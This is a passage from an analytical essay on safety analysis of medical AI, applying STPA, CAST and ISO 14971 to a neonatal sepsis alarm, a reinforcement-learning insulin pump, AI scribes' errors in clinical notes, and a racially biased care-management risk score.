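The effect of an error depends on the context as much as on the error itself. If a physician has already taken blood and started antibiotics, a missed alarm changes nothing unless she is reassured by the lack of an alarm and stops the treatment. If the ward responds to an alarm with an hour of closer observation instead of antibiotics, a false alarm takes up some of a nurse's time. A late alarm is not a wrong output in the ordinary sense, since the infant does have sepsis, and a test that checked only whether the model ever raised an alarm for each sick infant would count it as a success.

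Rismani and colleagues also list excessive alerts among the warning system's unsafe behaviours. After a week of false alarms, a physician may start to ignore them and then miss a case where the alarm is right. A false alarm that did no harm to one infant can therefore contribute to a late diagnosis for another. An analyst who judged each alarm by its effect on one patient would not find this scenario.

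These UCAs are hard to write for a real ward because hospitals have not settled what staff should do when such an alarm sounds. In *The Honest Problem* (2026), one of the model's developers writes that no hospital was using it as of spring 2026, and that no prediction tool of this kind has a validated response protocol. Even with HeRO, a heart-rate monitor cleared by US regulators, neonatologists respond to a rising score in different ways. Some might order a blood test or start antibiotics, and others might wait. The false-alarm UCA above assumes that the ward requires antibiotics after an alarm. Unless analysts know whether it does, they can't tell how dangerous a false alarm is, however well they have measured the model's performance.

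According to the same post, a randomised trial published in 2011 found that the HeRO monitor reduced deaths among infants with very low birth weight. So a warning can save lives before anyone agrees on the best response, which is a reason not to give the missing protocol too much weight. But the trial doesn't show that the Dutch model would also reduce deaths, or that its false alarms would be harmless.

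### An insulin dose that nobody reviews

An artificial pancreas measures a patient's glucose with a sensor and delivers insulin through a pump. Current devices use conventional algorithms. The Canadian researchers in this case want to use reinforcement learning to fit the doses to each patient. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Developers are looking for the policy π* with the highest expected total reward:

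π* = arg max E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | π ]

Here rₜ is the reward at time step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For an insulin pump, the state would include recent glucose readings, the action would be a dose, and the reward might be high when glucose stays in a healthy range. Rismani and colleagues note that if the designers choose the reward badly, it could favour a quick fall in glucose over the patient's long-term health.

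When the system boundary is drawn around the working device, the insulin pump analysis identifies two hazards: the artificial pancreas gives a larger dose than the patient needs at that time, or a smaller one. When the boundary is drawn around the design of the model, the hazards are the same except that the doses are simulated. The wrong output and the hazard are therefore almost the same thing at both boundaries. Only a pump comes between the agent's dose and the patient, whereas a physician has to act on a sepsis alarm before an infant receives antibiotics.

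An inaccurate model output and a hazard are still not identical for the insulin pump. Rismani and colleagues list seven loss scenarios for the device, and only two concern the design and training of the agent. The other five involve the glucose sensor, the pump and its tubes, or a mismatch between the pump's controller and the agent. If a tube is blocked, the agent can order the right dose and the patient still gets too little.

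A faulty sensor is worse because it can both cause an overdose and hide it. If the sensor reads too high, the agent orders a dose that suits the reading but is too large for the patient. The agent then uses the same sensor to check the dose's effect. In Rismani and colleagues' control structure, the patient has no direct way to tell the agent or the pump that something is wrong. A low-glucose alarm would not help if it relied on this sensor. A finger-prick test would help, but only if the patient had a reason to do one.

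Delay makes detection harder, because insulin delivered under the skin works over several hours and its full effect is not visible when the next decision is due. Suppose a patient's glucose is high at eight in the evening and she needs three units. The agent gives three. At 8.20 the reading has hardly moved, so it gives three more, and at 8.40 another three. Any one of these doses would have been right on its own, but together they are three times what she needed. When her glucose later falls sharply, the pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what it has already given. She has to eat sugar, and she may be asleep. Too little insulin is usually easier to correct, since the pump can give more.

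A limit built into the pump would apply regardless of what the agent ordered, but its usefulness depends on how the designers define it. A maximum of four units per dose would have allowed all three doses. A maximum of six units in any two hours would have blocked the third, though it might also leave the patient short of insulin after a large meal. Such limits protect against gross overdoses, but they would not correct smaller dosing errors or supply a dose that the agent failed to order.

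Few conditions for harm therefore remain: the error must be large enough to matter, the pump must deliver the wrong dose, and both the device and the people involved must fail to notice in time to compensate. For the sepsis model, analysts also have to ask whether a physician sees the alarm, believes it and acts on it. Any of these steps can stop the model's error, but the physician can also introduce new errors.

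### When analysts cannot list the actions in advance

Listing unsafe control actions, STPA's third step, is manageable for a clerk whose only choice is whether to order a courier. A learned policy may choose from a continuous range of actions many times a minute, using a rule spread across the weights of a neural network, so analysts cannot check every combination of state and action.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) deal with this by analysing stretches of behaviour instead of individual commands. They divide a mission into subtasks, mainly by phase, and treat each subtask as a control action. They train the agent on the whole mission, so that it can learn strategies that span several phases, but test it on one subtask at a time. During testing, they systematically vary the conditions, for example by adding sensor noise, delaying the motors' response or increasing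 the wind. They use the recorded runs to identify which unsafe actions occurred and under what conditions. They then either limit where the agent may operate or change its training, and test again.

Their case study is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and coming closer is the first of their three hazards. They divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. Instead of thousands of possible motor commands, they consider four unsafe control actions (UCAs), such as failing to start avoiding an obstacle early enough or failing to turn away strongly enough.

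After 20 million training steps, the agent had to get past a tree in various winds:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate fell to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength, some too weak and others too strong in the wind. They conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of constant size and winds up to 4.5 metres per second.

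That conclusion is too generous. The drone violated the minimum separation even in the windless runs, which had a 100% success rate, so by the analysts' own definition the hazard occurred without a crash. The success rate measures only whether the drone got past the tree, not how close it came. There were also only 20 runs, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

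Senczyszyn and colleagues responded to the violations by adding a penalty for flying too close to obstacles and further training in wind, but they left the retraining results for later work. The case therefore shows that the method can find weaknesses in a policy, but whether it can remove them is still untested. They acknowledge that the method can miss rare failures and that a simulation may not behave like the real world.

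The same approach could suit the insulin agent. The subtasks might be a night's sleep, a meal and a period of exercise, and testers could delay the glucose readings or add a snack that nobody entered into the device. They should measure how far and for how long glucose leaves the safe range, not only whether the simulated patient ends the day within it. Operating limits would be harder to use, though. An operator can ground a drone in a strong wind, but a patient still needs insulin when the agent is unreliable. Another controller, perhaps the conventional algorithm, would have to take over, and analysts would need to examine the handover as well.

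### Whether the answer should depend on the boundary

As with the planning software, the right hazard depends on what the people using the analysis control. Developers can change the features, the alarm threshold and the tests, but they can't make a physician order a blood culture, so they need a hazard stated in terms of the model's output. The hospital needs one stated in terms of diagnosis and treatment. To this extent, the hazard should depend on the system boundary, and the same missed case of sepsis can be part of a hazard in the developers' analysis and a cause of one in the hospital's.

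It is correct only if the developers derive their requirement from what happens on the ward. The limit of three alarms a day is a good example, because it depends on how many alarms staff can get before they stop paying attention. An accuracy target chosen without the ward in mind could be useless. In the matched data, 84% of the infants did not have sepsis, so a model that never raised an alarm would meet a target of 80% accuracy but catch no cases.

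Developers also have to pass requirements to the hospital. If the model gives early warning in about half of cases, the hospital needs a rule that staff never delay a test because there was no alarm. The developers can't enforce that rule, so they need to tell the hospital how often the model gives early warning, which it may otherwise never learn.

Because the findings depend on the boundary, separate analyses can miss a hazard. A supplier can leave the physician out of its analysis, and a hospital can leave the model's performance to the supplier. Each analysis may be sound by itself, but neither may cover the response to an alarm. Someone could also easily choose a boundary that makes an unsafe design look acceptable. Rismani and colleagues warn more generally that people could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design, and point out that analysts' values and assumptions affect the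 findings.

In the insulin case, the mistake is different. The narrower analysis lists a larger dose than the patient needs as a hazard, and that hazard should have stayed on the list when the boundary widened. At the widest boundary, which includes the physician and the patient's family, the two hazards are that the physician misdiagnoses the patient's condition and that the physician cannot monitor the patient's status. Rismani and colleagues do include wrong delivery of insulin among the UCAs at this boundary, but an overdose from the pump can endanger a patient when neither hazard is present, because her physician may have diagnosed her correctly and be able to see every reading.

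Analysts who draw several boundaries can check for this by looking for each hazard from a narrower analysis in the wider one, either as a hazard or as a cause of one. The sepsis analysis passes because the narrower hazard, a model that misses too many cases, can lead to the wider one, a late diagnosis. The insulin analysis would pass if its widest boundary had a third hazard, that the patient receives more or less insulin than she needs. The agent's wrong dose and the family's failure to notice a broken pump would then both be causes of that hazard.

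## Error rates and clinical harm in summaries of medical consultations

Language models now draft clinical notes for doctors. Each note contains many statements, and different people may rely on it for years, whereas a sepsis alarm is a single output that someone has to respond to within hours. The software, known as an AI scribe or ambient voice technology, records a consultation, transcribes it and has a language model summarise the transcript. The doctor should then correct the draft before it enters the patient's record. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) reports that one health system documented more than 2.5 million consultations this way in a single year.

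Draft notes contain two main kinds of error. An invention, which most researchers call a hallucination, is information with no basis in the consultation. An omission is relevant information that the note leaves out, which can make the note dangerous even if every sentence in it is true.

### Counting errors in 450 notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, describe what they believed was the largest manual evaluation of LLM-written consultation notes at the time. All worked for Tortus AI, which had a note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly of mock primary care consultations, and used GPT-4 to write the notes. In one experiment, clinicians wrote notes for comparison.

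Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two comparing each note to its transcript sentence by sentence. A senior clinician settled any disagreement. They marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The last two rows below show their totals divided by the 450 notes.

| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
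| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were over three times as many major omissions as major inventions, because omissions were much more common overall. Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely to lead to harm because a larger share of them were major, which is true of any single error. The headline percentages understate how much more common omissions were, because the invention rate is a share of the sentences in the notes and the omission rate is a share of the much larger number of sentences in the transcripts.

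The headline rates also average over good and bad prompts. The counts for 25 notes changed a great deal when the developers changed their instructions to the same model:

| Change | Inventions | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template and more detailed style rules | Major: 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | Major: 4 to 25; minor: 5 to 29 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
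| Successive revisions of a prompt for structured output | All: 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

In the first comparison, the earlier prompt warned the model that every decision was a matter of life or death and had to be 100% accurate. The later prompt dropped this warning and told the model to list relevant symptoms the patient did not have and to always record whether there were drug allergies. The template also changed, so the result doesn't show which of these differences helped. The second change made the notes so much worse that the developers ruled it out before assessing its clinical safety.

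GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so these error rates are dated. The effect of the prompts still matters for anyone specifying accuracy. The same model produced 61 major omissions with one prompt and none with another, so an error rate describes a model together with its instructions and the software around it.

These samples are small, so a fall from four major inventions to one could be due to chance. A prompt that produced no major omissions in 25 notes could still produce them in up to about 11% of notes, at the 95% confidence level. The developers also refined their prompts on the same consultations they used to score them.

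Asgari and colleagues report that the model made fewer errors than doctors do when given their best prompts, based on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their own comparison was less favourable to the model, because the clinicians' notes had fewer omissions than the model's, though slightly more inventions.

The count also differs from a count of false statements. If a patient is allergic to penicillin but never mentions it, and the model writes that she is allergic, the reviewers would mark the statement as invented. If speech recognition gets a drug's name wrong and the model repeats it, a reviewer with only the transcript would miss the error. Such errors can be common. When Ontario's procurement agency tested 20 AI scribes on recorded consultations, 12 wrote down a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, according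 to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found inaccuracies in the notes from most of the scribes the province had approved, and judged the evaluation inadequate.

### What a risk matrix adds to an error rate

An error rate counts every mistake equally. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to rate errors in drafts of their own notes. The 0-to-5 scale measured how much harm an error might do if left uncorrected. An irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer scored 1. An instruction the physician had never given, to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, scored 4.

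Asgari and colleagues make a similar distinction with a risk matrix, a grid that medical device makers use to combine how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. Their likelihood scale has five bands, from "very low" for errors in fewer than 1% of notes to "very high" for errors in more than 90%. Their severity scale also has five levels, based on how badly people are hurt and how many. A brief minor injury to one patient is "minor", one death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic". A developer can therefore see that a rare fabrication in the treatment plan may matter more than a common error in the social history.

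ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, distinguishes three things that the matrix combines. A **hazard** is a potential source of harm. A **hazardous situation** is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. **Harm** is the injury or damage. If a note omits a penicillin allergy, the incomplete note is the hazard, the hazardous situation arises when a doctor relying on the note is about to prescribe penicillin, and the patient's allergic reaction is the harm.

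A "hazard" in STPA is closer to what ISO 14971 calls a "hazardous situation" than to what it calls a "hazard". An engineer who follows ISO 14971 can therefore call the incomplete note a hazard, while an STPA analyst calls it a cause of a hazard, even when they agree on the facts.

In ISO 14971, risk combines the severity of harm with the probability that harm occurs. The standard's guidance splits that probability into two parts:

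P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. For the missing allergy, P₁ is the probability that the draft omits the allergy, the doctor overlooks the omission, and a later prescriber chooses penicillin without learning of the allergy some other way.

The likelihood scale that Asgari and colleagues use covers only the first of these factors, because it counts how many notes contain an error. Their severity scale describes the resulting harm. Combining the two in a matrix amounts to assuming that every step between the error and the harm goes wrong. This is a reasonable precaution, similar to STPA's worst-case rule, but it gives the same score to a scribe whose drafts a doctor checks against the transcript and to one whose drafts go straight into the record. It also doesn't help a hospital decide which step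 to improve.

Another weakness of the likelihood scale is that a small share of notes can involve many patients. The 31 physicians in the Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months. An error in 0.9% of them would count as "very low" but affect about 68 notes.

### A penicillin allergy, omitted or invented

A simple control structure from STPA, which Asgari and colleagues did not use, can fill in the steps that their matrix leaves out. Suppose a woman sees her general practitioner (GP) about a chest infection. In one version, she says penicillin once made her throat swell, and the draft omits it. In the other, she says her sister is allergic to penicillin, and the draft records the allergy as the patient's own. The Davis physicians reported a mistake much like the second, in which a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

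The GP is the first controller. She listens to the patient, reads the draft note, and edits or approves it. Her approval puts the note into the record and updates a separate allergy list, which the prescribing software checks. The second controller is whoever next prescribes for this patient, perhaps a hospital doctor eight months later. He reads the record, may question the patient, and orders a drug.

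The analysis needs to include two hazards. The health service could give a patient a drug she is allergic to, or it could withhold a drug she needs and could safely take. The corresponding unsafe control actions are that the second doctor orders penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, or does not order it for a patient who needs it and is not allergic.

| | The draft omits a real allergy | The draft invents an allergy |
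|---|---|---|
| GP's review | She has to notice that something is missing | She can compare a visible statement with her memory |
| Allergy list | Empty | Penicillin |
| Prescribing software | No warning | A warning whenever someone orders penicillin |
| Next prescriber | May order penicillin | Orders another drug, perhaps a less effective one |
| How the error may come to light | The patient mentions the allergy, or has a reaction | The patient denies the allergy, or a test rules it out |

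Omitting the allergy from the draft does no harm on the day of the consultation, because the GP heard about it and prescribes something else. The patient is at risk later, from a prescriber who wasn't in the room. That prescriber could ask the patient, but she may be confused or unconscious. The original transcript would also help, if the clinic has kept it and the prescriber has access. The prescribing software relies on the same incomplete record, so it isn't an independent safeguard. The insulin pump has the same weakness because it relies on a single sensor.

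An accurate draft can lead to the same reaction. If the draft mentions the allergy but nobody copies it to the allergy list, the software still gives no warning, and the hospital doctor has to find one sentence in an old note. Checking the draft against the transcript would not reveal this problem.

The invented allergy is easier to catch at first but may stay in the record longer. Once it is recorded, doctors avoid penicillin, so the patient never takes the drug that would prove the record wrong. She is usually unharmed because another antibiotic works. Harm occurs when penicillin is clearly the best treatment, or when finding an alternative delays treatment of a serious infection.

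A draft that wrongly stated that the patient has no known allergies would be worse than either error. If the record doesn't mention allergies, a careful prescriber may ask about them, but a clear denial gives him a reason not to. About 30% of the inventions that Asgari and colleagues found were false negations of this kind, which they considered the most concerning type. The instruction to always record whether there are allergies could make this error more likely, because the model might write "none" when the subject never came up. Asgari and colleagues guarded against this with a prompt that told the model to write "not mentioned" when the transcript lacked the information. This is more useful to the next prescriber than a blank space because it shows him that he needs to ask.

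### Whether doctors catch the errors

Raka and colleagues point out that the GP's correction of the scribe's draft is a safeguard only if the GP actually reviews the draft and can find the errors. They write that the published evidence on ambient scribes does not establish either condition. Most studies measure the time doctors save and how burdened they feel.

The nearest evidence is about other kinds of text. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited machine-written replies to patients' messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of these, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed the drafts were trustworthy. They had not spoken to the patients, so a GP who has just finished a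 consultation should do better.

A small test in an emergency department was more encouraging. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who did not was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote the notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, which suggests that doctors don't consider many of the omitted details important.

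*For the record*, a review of research on ambient scribes, cites evidence that human checking also cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition, an older technology, from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

The results of the two larger studies are consistent with that warning. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers, who had the transcript, found 3.8 omissions and 0.42 inventions per note. The Davis physicians, who mostly reviewed their own notes within a day, reported at least one omission in 18% of 356 notes and at least one invention in 11.5%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the scribes, patients and questions differed, and the Davis survey asked only about omissions of information that the physician would have written down. But the gap between the studies is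 much wider for omissions than for inventions, as one would expect if doctors working from memory overlook many omissions.

In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of the assessed drafts contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm. In a larger set of 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. They may have reviewed those notes and found nothing to correct, since about two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no reported problems. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

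Time limits how carefully clinicians can check summaries. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted a scribe saved 13 minutes of work in the record system for every eight scheduled hours. If a doctor sees 20 patients in that time, the saving is less than 40 seconds per patient. *For the record* covers simulations in which clinicians spent an average of four and a half minutes editing each draft.

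Better software could make the checking quicker. Asgari and colleagues built an interface that showed reviewers the closest match in the note for each passage in the transcript. A scribe could use the same technique to give the GP a list of only the passages about allergies and medicines that have no match in her draft. She would then see the sentence about her patient's swollen throat instead of having to remember it. The list would not help if the speech recognition had missed the sentence, or if the GP ignored the list.

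### Official guidance and the doctor's review

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing and incorrect information among the clinical hazards, using "hazard" in a sense closer to ISO's than to STPA's. It tells health organisations to keep a hazard log, prepare a safety case and audit the notes. It also warns of over-reliance and asks organisations to make sure users approve any output before anyone acts on it.

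A doctor's review also affects how the law treats a scribe. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives examples of which products count as medical devices. A scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device. An identical scribe is a medical device if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis, as is a scribe that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself. The MHRA decides based on what the maker intends the product to do, so two scribes with the same error rate can have different legal statuses.

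The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects to the exemption for scribes that only summarise. Earlier NHS rules required suppliers to register as makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports the criticism that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

The critics are right that the exemption relies heavily on a safeguard that researchers have barely measured. However, Class I registration would have done little to measure it, because only Class IIa and above require certification by an outside body. It would be more useful to require suppliers and hospitals to report how many planted errors doctors catch, with separate figures for omissions and inventions.

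The MHRA also tells manufacturers to reduce risk through design before they rely on warnings, which it ranks as the weakest measure. Telling doctors to read every draft carefully is not much stronger than a warning. A scribe that made the GP confirm the allergy list separately before approving the rest of the note would come closer to a design measure. She could still get into the habit of confirming the list without reading it.

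The need for such a measure will grow as scribes do more. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders that the head of the MHRA also signed, expects future products to support ordering medicines. If a scribe left out the penicillin allergy and then prepared an order for penicillin, the omission could cause harm the same day. The prescribing software would find an empty allergy list and give no warning, so the GP would have to remember the allergy from the consultation.

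## A care-management score that predicted cost well and medical need badly

Many American health systems used a risk score to find the patients who most needed help. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, and it did that well, but it ranked Black patients too low for their medical need. People therefore dispute whether to check the score against cost or need, whereas they agree that a clinical note should match the consultation.

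The hospitals were filling places in high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get a place. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They do not name its maker, but *Incident 124* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, attributes it to Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

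### Equal scores and unequal illness

The researchers obtained scores, insurance claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of each patient's claims, which included diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

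Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was calibrated across the two groups. A score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score had nearly equal costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

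The score could predict cost well and medical need badly because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including discrimination, mistrust between patients and doctors, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to appointments.

Suppose Ruth and Denise have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Ruth lives near a hospital and sees three specialists, so she will cost $12,000 next year. Denise can't take time off work and sees none, so she will cost $9,000. A model that predicts both figures to the dollar ranks Ruth above Denise. If the care-management program has one place left, Ruth gets it, although Denise is just as ill and already gets less care.

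To estimate the size of the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps at the 97th percentile. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the disparity, but it doesn't predict what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no model knows in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, and those had a smaller effect. For the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, they found:

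| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was the best at predicting the target it was trained on. Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those identified, even though the patient data and training method stayed the same.

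### The accident analysis

CAST, the companion to STPA for analyzing past accidents, uses the same kind of control structure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists earlier uses of CAST on the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. It also notes that a team with a finished STPA can start a CAST investigation quickly because it already has the control structure and the unsafe control actions.

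Walsh and Schulker (2025) apply CAST's five steps to the care-management score in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, an SEI slide deck. They begin by assembling the basic facts. The loss is death or injury, the hazard is that the system did not enrol high-risk patients in the programme, and the safety constraint is that it must enrol them. They also list the events from the programme's launch to the discovery of the disparity.

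CAST normally starts from an observed loss, but here the analysts inferred the loss from the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues measured how ill patients were at each score, but did not measure how many were harmed because they missed a place. The constraint is also impossible to meet if there are more high-risk patients than places. A more useful definition of the hazard would be that the programme gives a place to one patient while a sicker patient who would benefit as much goes without.

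The second step is to model the control structure. Administrators approve or reject the software, and machine-learning engineers train it on past claims. The software enrols some patients and refers others to doctors, who can enrol them. Clinical data flow from the patients to the software and the doctors.

In this diagram, the software makes enrolment decisions by itself. Walsh and Schulker state that patients above the 97th percentile were automatically enrolled, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe them as automatically identified for enrolment. Only 1.3% of their sample was enrolled, so more than half of the patients in the top 3% can't have been enrolled. Enrolment depended largely on how doctors responded to the scores, and on eligibility rules. The score was therefore closer to feedback for the people who made the decision than to a control action.

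For the third step, the analysts examine each controller. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what to identify: the controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context, and any flaws in its process model. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, explain that attention to context helps to prevent hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how easily one could have foreseen an accident. Walsh and Schulker's findings were:

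| Controller | Responsibility | Part in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect substitute for need | Could not see how the model worked; had no feedback on its effectiveness in use |
| Engineers | Build a model that helps to do this | Chose the imperfect substitute | Knew little of the medical and social context; had no better measure of need; had no feedback from use |
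| Software | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | Predicted future claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | The model assigned patients automatically; doctors trusted it and had similar biases |

Unlike Schulker's earlier list for the planning software, these entries state the context that made each action unsafe. But one of the reasons is doubtful, because the manufacturer had a better measure of need or could have built one. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores.

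Convention probably explains more of the choice to predict cost. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar models. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) treat this as a case of poor risk perception, in which the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of target concealed it.

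In the fourth step, Walsh and Schulker look for flaws in the structure as a whole and find three. First, the software had too much authority over decisions. Second, administrators and doctors did not know how it assigned scores, and the engineers lacked the social and medical knowledge that those groups could have supplied. Third, nobody received feedback on how the model performed in use. Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients.

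### The four recommendations

The last step of CAST is a programme of improvements. Walsh and Schulker recommend that health systems and developers involve subject experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the model, train it on a different target, publish anonymised results of its decisions, and explore other ways to divide the work between people and software.

Changing the target has the most supporting evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to replace future cost with an index that combined cost and health. This reduced the 48,772 excess conditions by 84%, to 7,758, without requiring changes to the model's inputs or training method. The test used existing data, so it shows that the scores became fairer with respect to illness, but not that more patients stayed well.

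An expert panel might have helped, but many experts had already accepted cost as a target. The panel would have needed at least one member assigned to find out what the score left out, with the data to do so.

Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's sample and 19.2% of those in the programme. A report that gave only these two numbers would have misleadingly suggested that the programme favoured Black patients. To reveal the disparity, the report would also have had to show how ill the patients were and compare patients near the threshold who did and did not get a place. An average number of conditions for all enrolled patients, without a breakdown by race, would not have been enough.

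### Whether the score was simply inaccurate

An obvious reply is that the score was just inaccurate, and that its developers measured its accuracy against the wrong thing. The paper supports this well, since the software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. A score that puts Ruth above Denise is wrong about need. If an inaccurate output is one that doesn't match the answer it is meant to give, and the hospital's purpose determines that answer, then this output is inaccurate.

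The reply is correct, but it would not have helped the developers until they knew the right target. Neither more testing against cost nor a model that predicted cost more accurately would have revealed that target. The more accurate model might even have made matters worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They ask what happens to predictions of a true outcome when developers give more information to a model that predicts a substitute for it.

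Let X be a patient's current diagnoses, Z her past spending, Y her true need, and Ĉ the best prediction of her cost from X and Z together. In a slightly rearranged form of their theorem, adding Z to a model that already has X changes the mean squared error on need by:

E[Var(Ĉ | X)] − 2 E[Cov(Ĉ, Y | X)]

The first term measures how much the extra information spreads out the predictions for patients with the same diagnoses, and it can't be negative. The second term reduces the error only if, among those patients, the ones with higher predicted costs also have greater needs. Ruth and Denise have the same diagnoses and the same needs, but their past spending raises Ruth's predicted cost and lowers Denise's. This makes both cost predictions more accurate but only adds error to the ranking by need.

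Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then trained two models to predict future cost on a synthetic version of the hospital's data. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only 128 of them, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race and age. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year and selected more Black patients. A developer who compared the models only by their accuracy on cost would have had no reason to prefer the smaller model.

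Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem without needing CAST, because they knew what the programme was for, could link the scores to health records, and compared patients at the thresholds where the hospital made decisions. Walsh and Schulker did their analysis six years later, already knowing about the problem, so the case is not evidence that a hazard analysis would have found it in advance. One might well have, because a team that writes down "a sicker patient goes without a place" has to ask how the hospital knows who is sicker.

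Need may also be a proxy. A programme should choose the patients it can help most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But someone with five well-managed conditions might gain less from a nurse's attention than someone with two that are out of control. A count of chronic conditions also depends on diagnosis. If Denise rarely sees a doctor, her record may omit a kidney disease that Ruth's doctors would have caught, so the new target could retain part of the old bias.

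The right target also depends on which loss the hospital wants to prevent and how the programme prevents it. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable to the extent that the programme exists to save money. But they add that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital concerned only with its budget would therefore have done better to predict avoidable costs.

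### Why the doctors' review did little

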